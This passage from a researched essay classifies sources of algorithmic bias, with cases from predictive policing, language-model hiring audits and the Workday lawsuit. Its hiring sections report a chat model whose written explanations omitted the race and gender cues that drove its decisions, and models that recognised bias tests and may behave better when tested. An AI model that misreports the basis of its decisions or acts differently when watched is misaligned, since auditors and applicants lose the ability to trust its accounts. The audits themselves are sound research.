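- **Optimisation:** which errors they try hardest to avoid, such as false alarms or missed cases.

Emergent bias can be treated as the product of a feedback loop. A decision-maker acts on an environment, observes the result, updates its model and acts again, and bias can build up with each round. Predictive policing is one of the main examples.

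This gives feedback loops a clear place in the classification. It also implies that developers should study the whole cycle, because a test on a fixed set of data can't show how the data will change once police act on the predictions. Engineers who control aircraft and power grids already have methods for learning about a system while steering it, and Dobbe and colleagues suggest borrowing from them, though they warn that societies are harder to model. The list of technical sources is also useful, because "label bias" describes the fault in the health-care score much more precisely than "technical bias" does.

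However, many of the 1996 cases no longer fit if emergent bias is defined by feedback. The cash machine with instructions that most local people can't read has emergent bias, but its outputs don't change its later inputs. The British nationality program had no feedback either, and would just have gone out of date. The MIT scheduler made long jobs wait because processor time was scarce, and better knowledge of the jobs would not have created more of it. Dobbe and colleagues quote the older definition of emergent bias, which covers changes in knowledge, users and values, and then give examples of feedback without explaining how they fit that definition. It would be clearer to add feedback as a subtype of emergent bias and keep the old subtypes.

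### Evidence from real patrols

The urn model leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent burglaries, there will be fewer to record in a patrolled square, its score will fall, and patrols will move elsewhere. The loop then corrects itself instead of sending more and more patrols to the same square.

Jabri found signs of both effects in a large US jurisdiction. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the squares on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers were told to patrol with similar squares that they were not told to patrol. Serious property and violent crime fell by nearly 30 per cent in the patrolled squares, with no sign that it had moved to neighbouring areas. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, but the evidence was weaker.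 Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the forecast.

The study also found that, in and around the patrolled squares, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not among Black people. This disparity arose from what happened during patrols, so a perfectly accurate forecast might not have removed it. Jabri had data on which areas the maps marked for patrol, but not on where officers actually went.

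A randomised trial in Los Angeles gave a more favourable result. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests in three police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers were randomly given a map made by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The racial and ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests and crime were both about twice as high in the squares marked by the algorithm as in those marked by analysts, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

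This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop the algorithm, acknowledge that it doesn't show that either was fair. The trial was a poor test for feedback. It covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. Crimes from algorithm days and analyst days also went into the same record in each division, so a loop that built up over months would have affected the algorithm's maps and probably the analysts' too. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion over.

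The comparison with human analysts matters because a police force that gives up its software still has to decide where to send patrols. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under PredPol and under ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. Both produced feedback loops. Police detected the most crime under PredPol in seven of eight settings, and it was the most racially even method in five or six, depending on the measure. But inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time under PredPol in all eight settings, so its advantage might not last.

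The direction of the bias also depended on the crime data. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most settings when it used all crimes. Semsar and colleagues assumed that the records included every crime and that patrols don't deter crime, so the simulation can't predict what would happen in Baltimore. It does suggest that banning one product wouldn't end the feedback loop if police kept using their own records to assign patrols by hand.

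### Withdrawals, bans and newer systems

Motherboard's *Minority Retort* cites a 2014 survey in which 38 per cent of US police representatives said their departments already used predictive policing, and 70 per cent expected to adopt it within two to five years. Some departments near San Francisco were already giving it up. Milpitas dropped PredPol in 2014 and Richmond later cancelled its contract, partly because predicting crime didn't seem to prevent it. In 2020 Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, and Santa Cruz, another early customer, banned predictive policing. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023.

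Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, though the Act has separate provisions on feedback loops. In Britain, police still use algorithms to predict where and when crime will happen, according to Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a campaign for compulsory independent testing. A parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *New inquiry*, 2026).

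In the United States, predictive policing has moved from places to vehicles. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that the Border Patrol uses AI to scan number-plate camera records and flag "suspicious" driving patterns so that officers can stop the cars. Bank records now help to select drivers too, according to Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026).

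If the results of such stops go back into the system, it will learn only about the drivers it picked out. The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose would require that every other driver also have some chance of being stopped. Sending an occasional patrol down a quiet street does little harm to its residents, but stopping drivers at random detains people whom nobody has reason to suspect.

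## Language models that screen job applicants

Changing the health-care score's label removed most of its racial bias. An employer who asks a general-purpose language model whether to interview someone has no such label to change, because nobody trained the model on records of good and bad hires. Nobody wrote a rule about applicants' names either. If the model treats two equally qualified people differently, researchers can measure the difference, but they often can't trace it to particular data or a single decision by a developer.

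### From predicting text to judging a CV

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text from the words so far. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns which words tend to go together. If people on the web write more favourably about some groups than others, it learns that too, as the program that scored Mexican restaurants did.

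An employer can screen applicants by giving the model a job advertisement and a CV and asking for "yes" or "no". The model predicts this answer, like any other text, from everything in the prompt, including the applicant's name. Changing the name can therefore change the answer, even though nobody asked the model to consider race or gender.

Before release, developers also post-train the model so that its answers follow instructions and stated norms. People or other models write good answers or choose the better of two, and further training makes similar answers more likely. Post-training might weaken a prejudice the model learned from the original text. It might also remove the prejudice only from answers to direct questions, or overcorrect and reverse it.

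### Changing only the name

Economists have long tested employers by sending them fictitious CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same test on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. For each of about 6,000 American job postings, they made four pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one applicant at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether that applicant should get a telephone interview.

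The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, gave these answers for 24,024 pairs:

| Answers within the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same for both names | 22,628 |
| Yes to the White name only | 953 |
| Yes to the Black name only | 443 |

Pairs with the same answer cancel out, so the gap in selection rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should have split about 698 each way. Chance would rarely move either count more than 40 from 698, but both were off by 255. The four pairs for each posting aren't fully independent, but after allowing for this, Gao and colleagues still put the gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points. They cite a field experiment at 108 large American companies that found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters.

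The test shows that the name changed the decision, but not why. To tell whether the model marked one group down or the other up, researchers also need a CV with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included one and found that some models scored CVs with names below the nameless version, while others scored them above it.

### An audit that favoured White names

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers instead of writing an answer. A program can then rank CVs by how closely their numbers match those of a job description. They added names to 554 real CVs, matched them against 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and examined the closest 10 per cent of matches for each job. Testing three models on nine occupations gave 27 tests for each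 comparison between groups of names.

In Wilson and Caliskan's tests for race, the models significantly favoured White names in 85.1 per cent of tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. In the tests for gender, they favoured men's names in 51.9 per cent and women's names in 11.1 per cent. When the comparison was between White men's names and Black men's names, the models favoured the White names in all 27 tests.

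These percentages count tests and give little indication of how many interviews anyone would lose. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed one model's results for White and Black men, selecting the top 50 CVs for each job. On average, the selection rate of the group that did worse was 76 per cent of the other group's. An American rule of thumb treats anything below 80 per cent as a sign of discrimination, and 55 per cent of cases fell below it. Only 21 per cent fell below 67 per cent, the point at which a difference among 50 candidates becomes statistically significant.

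Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black names, to imitate the US population. When they used equally common names, the result reversed. Black names came out ahead in 51.9 per cent of tests and White names in 22.2 per cent. The models may therefore have favoured common names rather than White ones. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that the audit can't separate the effect of social associations from that of name frequency.

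A model might reject applicants with minority names because it learned a prejudice from its training text, which would be preexisting bias, or because it represents rare words poorly, which would be technical bias. Members of a minority will often have rarer names, so the cause may not matter to a rejected applicant, but it does matter to whoever has to fix the model. Comparing rare White names with common White names would help to identify the cause.

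### An audit that favoured Black and female names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps in the opposite direction. They tested chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on real CVs. With short prompts that warned against discrimination, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The gaps grew to as much as 12 per cent, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates, when they made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. In one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 per cent with the same warnings.

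The gap persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted phrases that might have explained its direction, such as those welcoming people from all backgrounds in the description of company culture at Meta, one of the companies. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 CVs depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

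The two audits don't contradict each other, because they tested different models on different tasks. Wilson and Caliskan used models further trained to match related texts, and ranked CVs by similarity. Karvonen and Marks used models post-trained as assistants, and had them make yes-or-no decisions. An employer who used an embedding model to find 100 promising CVs and a chat model to choose among them could get both biases.

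### Did post-training reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues' audit also suggests a change over time. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names or men's names. The table gives the results for some of the 14 models in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male applicants, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black or female ones.

| Model | Racial gap | Gender gap |
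|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the prejudice in the original training text and then became more precise. The OpenAI models fit this account, since GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, had no significant gap. But the audit includes only one model from 2023, and developers change much more than post-training between models. Model size may also matter, since Meta's Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the largest such gap in the audit, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had no significant racial gap.

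A better test would compare the same model before and after post-training. If it favoured White names beforehand, that bias would be preexisting. If it favoured Black names only afterwards, the new bias would probably be technical, an unintended result of trying to solve a different problem. But if the developers had deliberately rewarded answers that favoured Black applicants, the bias would count as preexisting. An outsider might therefore need the developers' instructions to classify it, much as American's internal papers showed why the airline wanted a different ranking.

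Karvonen and Marks found a repair that works without this information. Inside a language model, a long list of numbers represents each token. They averaged these lists over texts with White names or other signs of a White person, did the same for Black people, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. As the model read a CV, they moved each list to the midpoint along these directions. For one direction, the formula is

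v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v is the list, u is the direction (scaled to length one) and b is the midpoint. Suppose White names average 5 along u and Black names average 1. Then b is 3, and a list that starts at either 5 or 1 ends up at 3. In four open models, this reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 per cent. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, which deleting names would have missed. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Employers can do this only if they have access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide.

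### Newer models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent the models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, each asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black and White applicants at rates that differed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

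A model might treat applicants equally because it detects that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four identical profiles under different names, the models ranked them as ties every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually called it a test of bias. The researchers therefore also used lists in which the profiles varied in quality, and balanced the names across many lists. The models volunteered that these were bias tests only 2 per cent of the time, and demographics still had no significant effect. To check the method, the researchers planted a disparity of half a place in the triage rankings, which the method estimated at 0.48. It could not reliably detect planted disparities of a tenth of a place or less.

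This is good evidence that large name effects have disappeared from these models under simple prompts. But Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding details about an employer. An employer would need to repeat the test with its own prompt.

Other audits suggest that the bias an audit finds also depends on which groups it compares. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) tested 12 models and found that recent ones were less biased about race and gender but still biased about education. In India, according to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), one study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another found no significant effect of caste, gender or region in interview transcripts. The wording of job advertisements may also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study in which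 advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT's evaluations of candidates reproduced the pattern.

### Prejudice against a dialect

A model can pass every bias test that varies applicants' names and still penalise the way someone writes. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and Standard American English without mentioning race. In African American English, for example, "she be working late" means she often works late. The researchers then measured which adjectives and jobs the models associated with the writer.

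The newer models gave mostly favourable descriptions of Black people when asked about them directly. When dialect was the only clue to race, the descriptions were much less favourable and the jobs they assigned were less prestigious. Training on human feedback, a common form of post-training, had reduced the open prejudice but not the prejudice based on dialect. Vohra and Ravikiran cite this work when they warn that their results for names may not apply to dialect.

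The prejudice is preexisting in origin, because people looked down on African American English long before language models existed. That doesn't explain why post-training removed one form of the prejudice and left the other. The likely reason, a technical one, is that developers used a model's answers to questions about race as a proxy for how it would treat people. Emergent bias fits badly, since speakers of African American English were always likely to use a general-purpose American model or be judged by one.

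Measuring the dialect gap in the same model before and after post-training would show how much each source contributes. If the gap stayed the same, post-training would have failed to remove a preexisting bias, whereas a larger gap would mean that it had added a technical one. Either way, developers could include pairs of texts in different dialects in training and testing. Few people write a CV in dialect, but dialect may appear in a cover letter or the transcript of a recorded interview.

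### The candidate listed first

Travel agents tended to book flights from the top of Sabre's screen, and language models can also be sensitive to order. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked them to choose a candidate, then repeated the test with the names swapped. The models chose the woman more often, and most also favoured the candidate listed first. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels, the models chose men and women equally often. The gender gap also became negligible when the models rated one CV at a time.

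*Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that the position models favour depends on the candidates. Models tended to choose the first of two strong candidates, the second of two weak ones, and the middle one of three. The paper also found that, in pairs of one man and one woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8 per cent of the time and the candidate in the favoured position 92.8 per cent of the time.

An employer could present each pair of candidates in both orders and accept only a choice that stays the same. However, a candidate who wins in both orders must win once from the unfavoured position. If that position wins only 7.2 per cent of the time, at most 14.4 per cent of pairs can have a consistent winner, so at least 85.6 per cent would end in a tie. Swapping the order removes the bias but also shows that the model's choice in most pairs depended on the order.

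Newer models seem to have less of this problem. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, being listed first among four candidates improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on ranking, though the difference could be due to chance.

Technical bias fits best, because the preference comes from how the model processes a list. But an order effect is not always bias in the 1996 sense. If the employer shuffles the candidates, the effect could hurt anyone, like the random glitch that makes a credit adviser unreliable rather than biased. If the employer lists them alphabetically, the effect will hurt the same people every time, and some ethnic groups more than others. Preexisting bias would fit only if somebody chose the order to favour a group, and emergent bias only if a harmless order became harmful later, for example when a company began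 using the model on alphabetical lists.

Researchers can look for the technical cause by varying the parts of the list separately. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) shuffled the candidates' identifying letters without moving the candidates. One model's apparent preference for the first position was largely a preference for the letter A. Training a model directly on lists of candidates could also cause severe position bias, which a different design greatly reduced. The simplest precaution for employers is to have the model rate each candidate separately.

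### Applications written by a machine

Many applicants now use language models to write their applications, and many employers use them to assess those applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs written before such tools were common and had several models write new opening summaries for them. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human-written one. After the researchers controlled for length, tone, similarity to the rest of the CV and other measures of quality, the larger models still preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. This figure is the chance that a model chooses its own summary minus the chance that it chooses the human-written one, so GPT-4o, at 82 points, would choose its own 91 times in 100.

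Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with four of every ten CVs selected for interview. Applicants who had used the employer's model to write their summaries were between 23 and 60 per cent more likely to get an interview than equally qualified applicants who had written their own. The disadvantage to the second group was greatest in fields such as sales and accounting.

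They tried two remedies. In one, they told the model not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they took a majority vote among the original model and two small models with little preference for their own writing.

| Model | Self-preference | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
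| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote reduced self-preference more, but these figures alone don't show that it is a good way to hire. Small models that chose almost at random would also reduce self-preference, so an employer should check that the panel still recognises strong candidates.

Models also favour text written by certain other models. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine of them score the letters. The evaluators mostly ranked the writers similarly, and gave the lowest marks to two small models that people can run free on a laptop. The differences shrank when the evaluators also saw the CVs. Even then, in the worst combination of writers, about two of every 25 stronger candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that wrote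 their letter, in addition to those who would have lost it if everyone had used the same model.

The preference came mainly from measurable features of the writing. The evaluators most strongly rewarded letters that closely resembled the job advertisement. Together, these features explained almost exactly as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did, so little of a model's preference for a familiar author is likely to have another cause.

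A screener's bias against people who write their own applications is emergent if the employer set up the screener before machine-written applications became common. It isn't emergent if an employer buys the same screener today, because such applications are already common. In both cases, the bias is technical if the model treats resemblance to the job advertisement as a proxy for suitability. Preexisting bias explains only why some applicants can't pay for a better writing tool.

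An employer could look for the cause of the gap by having one program rewrite every application in the same plain style, without changing the facts, and scoring them again. If the gap disappeared, the employer could keep rewriting applications this way or ask applicants to fill in a standard form. If the gap remained, the letters probably differed in substance, for example because some models had selected more relevant experience from the CV.

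### Bias in a group of models

Testing models one at a time may miss a bias that develops between them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, two copies chose a name from the same list and earned points if their choices matched. Each copy remembered only its own recent rounds, but the group still settled on a shared name. Over many games, it settled on some names more often than others, even when a copy with no memory of earlier rounds showed no preference.

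An invented example shows how this can happen. There are 100 copies and two names, P and Q. A new copy is equally likely to choose either, so the group starts about evenly split. After a mismatch, the copy that chose Q switches to P 60 per cent of the time, while the copy that chose P switches to Q only 40 per cent of the time. Each mismatch therefore increases the number of copies choosing P by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. After about 250 mismatches, all the copies will probably choose P, even though a test of any copy's first choice would have found no preference for either name.

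The experiment wasn't about hiring, but something similar could happen if one employer screened applicants with several models that were given one another's decisions. If the models converged on one type of applicant for no good reason, they would all reject everyone else.

The 1996 category of emergent bias fits this case poorly, even though "emergent" is the natural word for it, because the users, their values and what people know all stay the same, as they do in the feedback loops of predictive policing. In the invented example the bias is technical, because it comes from the way each copy responds to a mismatch. To find out whether the same is true of real models, researchers could give a single copy many different histories of the game and compare its responses. If the copy treated both names alike after every possible history, and the game's rules did too, nothing would make the group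 favor the same name in game after game. A repeated preference must therefore come from a difference that a test of first choices would miss. Preexisting bias would fit if that difference reflected something in the training text, such as a social prejudice, but there may be no such prejudice about a random letter used as a name.

An employer can test the group together as well as its members, or stop the models from seeing one another's decisions.

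### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over automated hiring began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells hiring software to employers. Mobley alleges that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

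Workday was not the employer in any of these cases, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

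In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss further claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims concern disability discrimination and California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. At a hearing, the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). Morgan (2026), in *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*, links the ruling on the California claims to Workday's headquarters in the state.

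None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminated or whether any difference in rejection rates had a legitimate business reason. On a motion to dismiss, a judge considers only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it occurred. The audits of language models can't be used to answer either question, because they tested other systems.

The claims that survived in 2024 rest on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects, without proof that anyone intended them. For claims about race, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 normally requires the person suing to identify the particular practice that caused the harm. If the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Someone rejected by a language model might need this exception, since even the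 model's developer may be unable to tell whether the training text, the post-training or the employer's prompt was responsible.

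## Objections and rival classifications

Many biases in the earlier cases fit more than one of the 1996 categories. The late start for some Toronto pupils looked both technical and emergent, and a speech recogniser trained on a narrow group of speakers could count as any of the three. Some critics see this overlap as a fault in the classification, and others have proposed alternatives designed for machine learning.

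### One pothole app and three kinds of bias

Stinson illustrates the overlap with Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys and sent their locations to a central system for allocating road repairs. The app was meant to make repairs fairer, but the researcher Kate Crawford pointed out in 2013 that wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so the system received more reports of their potholes.

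The bias could be preexisting, because phone ownership was unequal before the app existed. It could be technical, because the app relied on hardware that only some phones had. It could also be emergent, because the designers expected users to have technology that many residents lacked. Stinson finds it hard to say which is right, and concludes that the 1996 categories are a good starting point but too coarse for current debates.

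Part of the problem is that the three kinds of bias are defined by different criteria. As Stinson notes, preexisting and emergent bias are defined partly by time, since preexisting bias usually exists before the system and emergent bias typically appears after the design is finished. Technical bias is defined by its cause. A bias can therefore have a technical cause and still appear after the design is finished, as the feedback loop in predictive policing does.

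One reply is that several kinds of bias can contribute to the same result, and their definitions don't make them mutually exclusive. Suppose two districts have equal traffic and equally bad roads, but 40 per cent of cars carry the app in the first and 10 per cent in the second. The first district will send about four times as many reports. This difference requires both unequal phone ownership and a system that treats the number of reports as a measure of the number of potholes. The city could get the app to more drivers, or it could divide each street's reports by the number of journeys made there with the app. The second option is cheaper, but it can't help a street where nobody drives with the app. The correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed for police records has the same limit.

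The reply works less well for the emergent label, because the mismatch between expected and actual users is just the unequal ownership of phones described another way. The mismatch would be a separate cause if something had changed, for example if the city had designed the app for its own inspection vehicles and later come to rely on residents. Overlap between labels is a weakness only when they describe the same cause, as they do here.

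### Does bias come only from data?

Stinson also criticises a newer classification, which divides bias into biased data, biased people and, if they exist, biased algorithms. Many AI researchers accept only the first two kinds. In June 2020 people shared a picture in which a program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru disputed this in a heated public argument.

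More varied photographs would probably have helped in that case, but more varied data wouldn't always help. When Covid-19 cancelled British school exams in 2020, an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had given. Grades at state schools tended to fall, while those at private schools were more likely to rise. Stinson argues that the fault was in the model, not the data, which included every school's past results. The model tied pupils' grades too closely to their school's record. If a school had never had a pupil with the top grade, A*, none of its pupils could get one.

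Bias can also come from the objective an algorithm is designed to meet. Stinson cites research on k-means, a standard method of sorting data into groups. It places a chosen number of centres to keep the total distance between the data points and their centres low. If most points belong to a large, spread-out group, the method may put every centre there and none near a small group further away.

In a similar invented example, a health authority wants to build two clinics along a road where they will minimise the total distance households travel. Fifty households live at kilometre 0, fifty at kilometre 10 and five at kilometre 30.

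- With clinics at kilometres 0 and 10, only the five distant households have to travel. They go 20 kilometres each, or 100 in total.
- With one clinic at kilometre 30 and the other anywhere between 0 and 10, the five households have no journey, but the other hundred travel 500 kilometres in total.

The authority's rule selects the first plan. A rule that minimised the average journey of whichever group was worse off would select the second, in which the larger group travels 5 kilometres on average. The data are complete and accurate under both rules. Deciding which plan is fair requires a judgement about whose journeys matter, much like the judgement about short and long jobs in a computer's queue.

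Someone could answer that the authority's staff chose the rule, so the bias lies in people. Stinson thinks this confuses the location of a bias with responsibility for it. A bias may be located in the choice of problem, the collection of data, the design of the algorithm, the building of the model or its use. Whatever the location, the people involved may have discriminated on purpose, knowingly taken an unreasonable risk, failed to notice a risk they should have seen, or done nothing wrong. For example, face datasets that contain few Black women are biased, but Stinson attributes them mainly to wider conditions, such as who gets to work in computer science, and not to individual researchers.

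This distinction helps with the airline displays. The penalty for changing airlines could be any of the kinds of bias in the 1996 classification, but it was always in the ranking rule, and regulators only needed to know where it was to ban it.

Some researchers make the more sweeping claim that algorithms cannot be biased because they are mathematical abstractions. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, combine this with another idea common in AI research, that people are algorithms. Together, the two ideas imply that people cannot be biased, which is absurd. Bridewell and colleagues trace the problem partly to the several meanings of "bias", and offer a more careful version of the claim, that a general learning algorithm has no *social* bias before it receives any data.

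Even an untrained algorithm favours some solutions over others. A program that can fit only straight lines will get y = x² wrong however much data it receives. This preference, called inductive bias, is necessary for learning and isn't unfair in itself, but it could become unfair if a lender used a straight-line model that described most people well and a minority badly. The 1996 definition avoids much of this dispute because it applies to systems in use rather than to algorithms alone.

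### Three rival classifications

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. A system can meet one standard and violate another. Someone might deliberately train a health-care model on data that show a fairer population than the real one, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. Danks and London list five sources of bias:

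- **Training data:** the data differ from what the intended use requires, as when a self-driving car meant for the whole United States learns only from Pittsburgh.
- **Algorithmic focus:** the system uses information it should not use, or ignores information that is relevant.
- **Algorithmic processing:** the method itself is biased, often deliberately, for example to make predictions from small samples more stable.
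- **Transfer context:** people use the system outside its intended setting, as when they take a car trained in America to Britain, where traffic keeps left.
- **Interpretation:** a person or another program takes the output to mean something it doesn't.

Whether a bias is of the first or fourth kind depends on the system's intended use. If the maker had meant the car for the whole world, its trouble in Britain would come from the training data. Likewise, if a company sells the speech recogniser to everyone, the narrow recordings are a training data bias, whether or not the context changed.

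Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, classify biases by the stage at which they arise. They begin with two hypothetical models. The first detects heart attacks but misses more of them in women because its data include too few female patients, and adding more of their records improves it. The second predicts which job applicants are suitable, using ratings that people gave earlier applicants. It rates women lower, and adding more women to the data doesn't help because the ratings used as labels already contain the raters' prejudice.

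Suresh and Guttag describe machine learning as a chain of functions. A sampling function, s, selects people from a population. Two measurement functions, r and t, turn what the developers care about into recorded features and labels. Training then produces a function, f, that predicts the labels from the features. An evaluation function, k, measures how good f is, and a final function, h, turns predictions into decisions. Their seven sources of harm each have a place in this process:

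- **Historical bias** is in the world itself, so even perfect sampling and measurement would reproduce it.
- **Representation bias** comes from defining the population badly or from s. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, were taken in the United States and 1 per cent in China.
- **Measurement bias** comes from r or t, when a proxy is poor or is less accurate for some groups.
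- **Aggregation bias** comes from using one f for groups that need different ones. A general program for analysing tweets may take song lyrics for threats when it reads posts by young people in Chicago gangs.
- **Learning bias** comes from how developers train f. Making a model smaller, for example, can reduce its accuracy most on rare cases.
- **Evaluation bias** comes from k or the test data. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of two common collections of test faces, so developers could easily miss errors that affected them.
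- **Deployment bias** comes from h, as when judges use a tool that predicts reoffending to decide how long a sentence should be.

An earlier version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), listed six sources and did not include learning bias. Its examples of representation bias included data from smartphone apps, which can miss older and poorer people. Street Bump, which can be placed under any of the three 1996 kinds, fits easily into that category. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) also puts Street Bump in a single category, sampling bias.

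The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses three broader categories in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Systemic biases come from institutional practices that favour some social groups, whether or not anyone at the institution is prejudiced. Statistical and computational biases come from errors such as unrepresentative samples. Human biases are systematic errors in people's thinking, which can affect anyone who builds a system or acts on its output. NIST argues that developers have concentrated too much on statistical and computational biases and neglected the others.

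### Three cases under four classifications

The table applies each classification to three earlier cases. Most entries apply an author's definitions to a case the author did not classify.

| Classification | Speech recogniser | Health-care risk score | Policing feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Arguably any of the three; Bender and Friedman treat such cases as emergent | Technical, with a preexisting cause | Technical, though it appears only in use |
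| Danks and London | Training data | Interpretation | Training data |
| Suresh and Guttag | Representation | Measurement, with a historical cause | Measurement |
| NIST | Statistical, perhaps with a systemic cause | Statistical and systemic | Statistical, and systemic if the first records were skewed |

The speech recogniser needs recordings of more kinds of speakers, whichever classification one uses. Suresh and Guttag warn that choosing different labels or a different training objective may be misguided when the problem is the sample.

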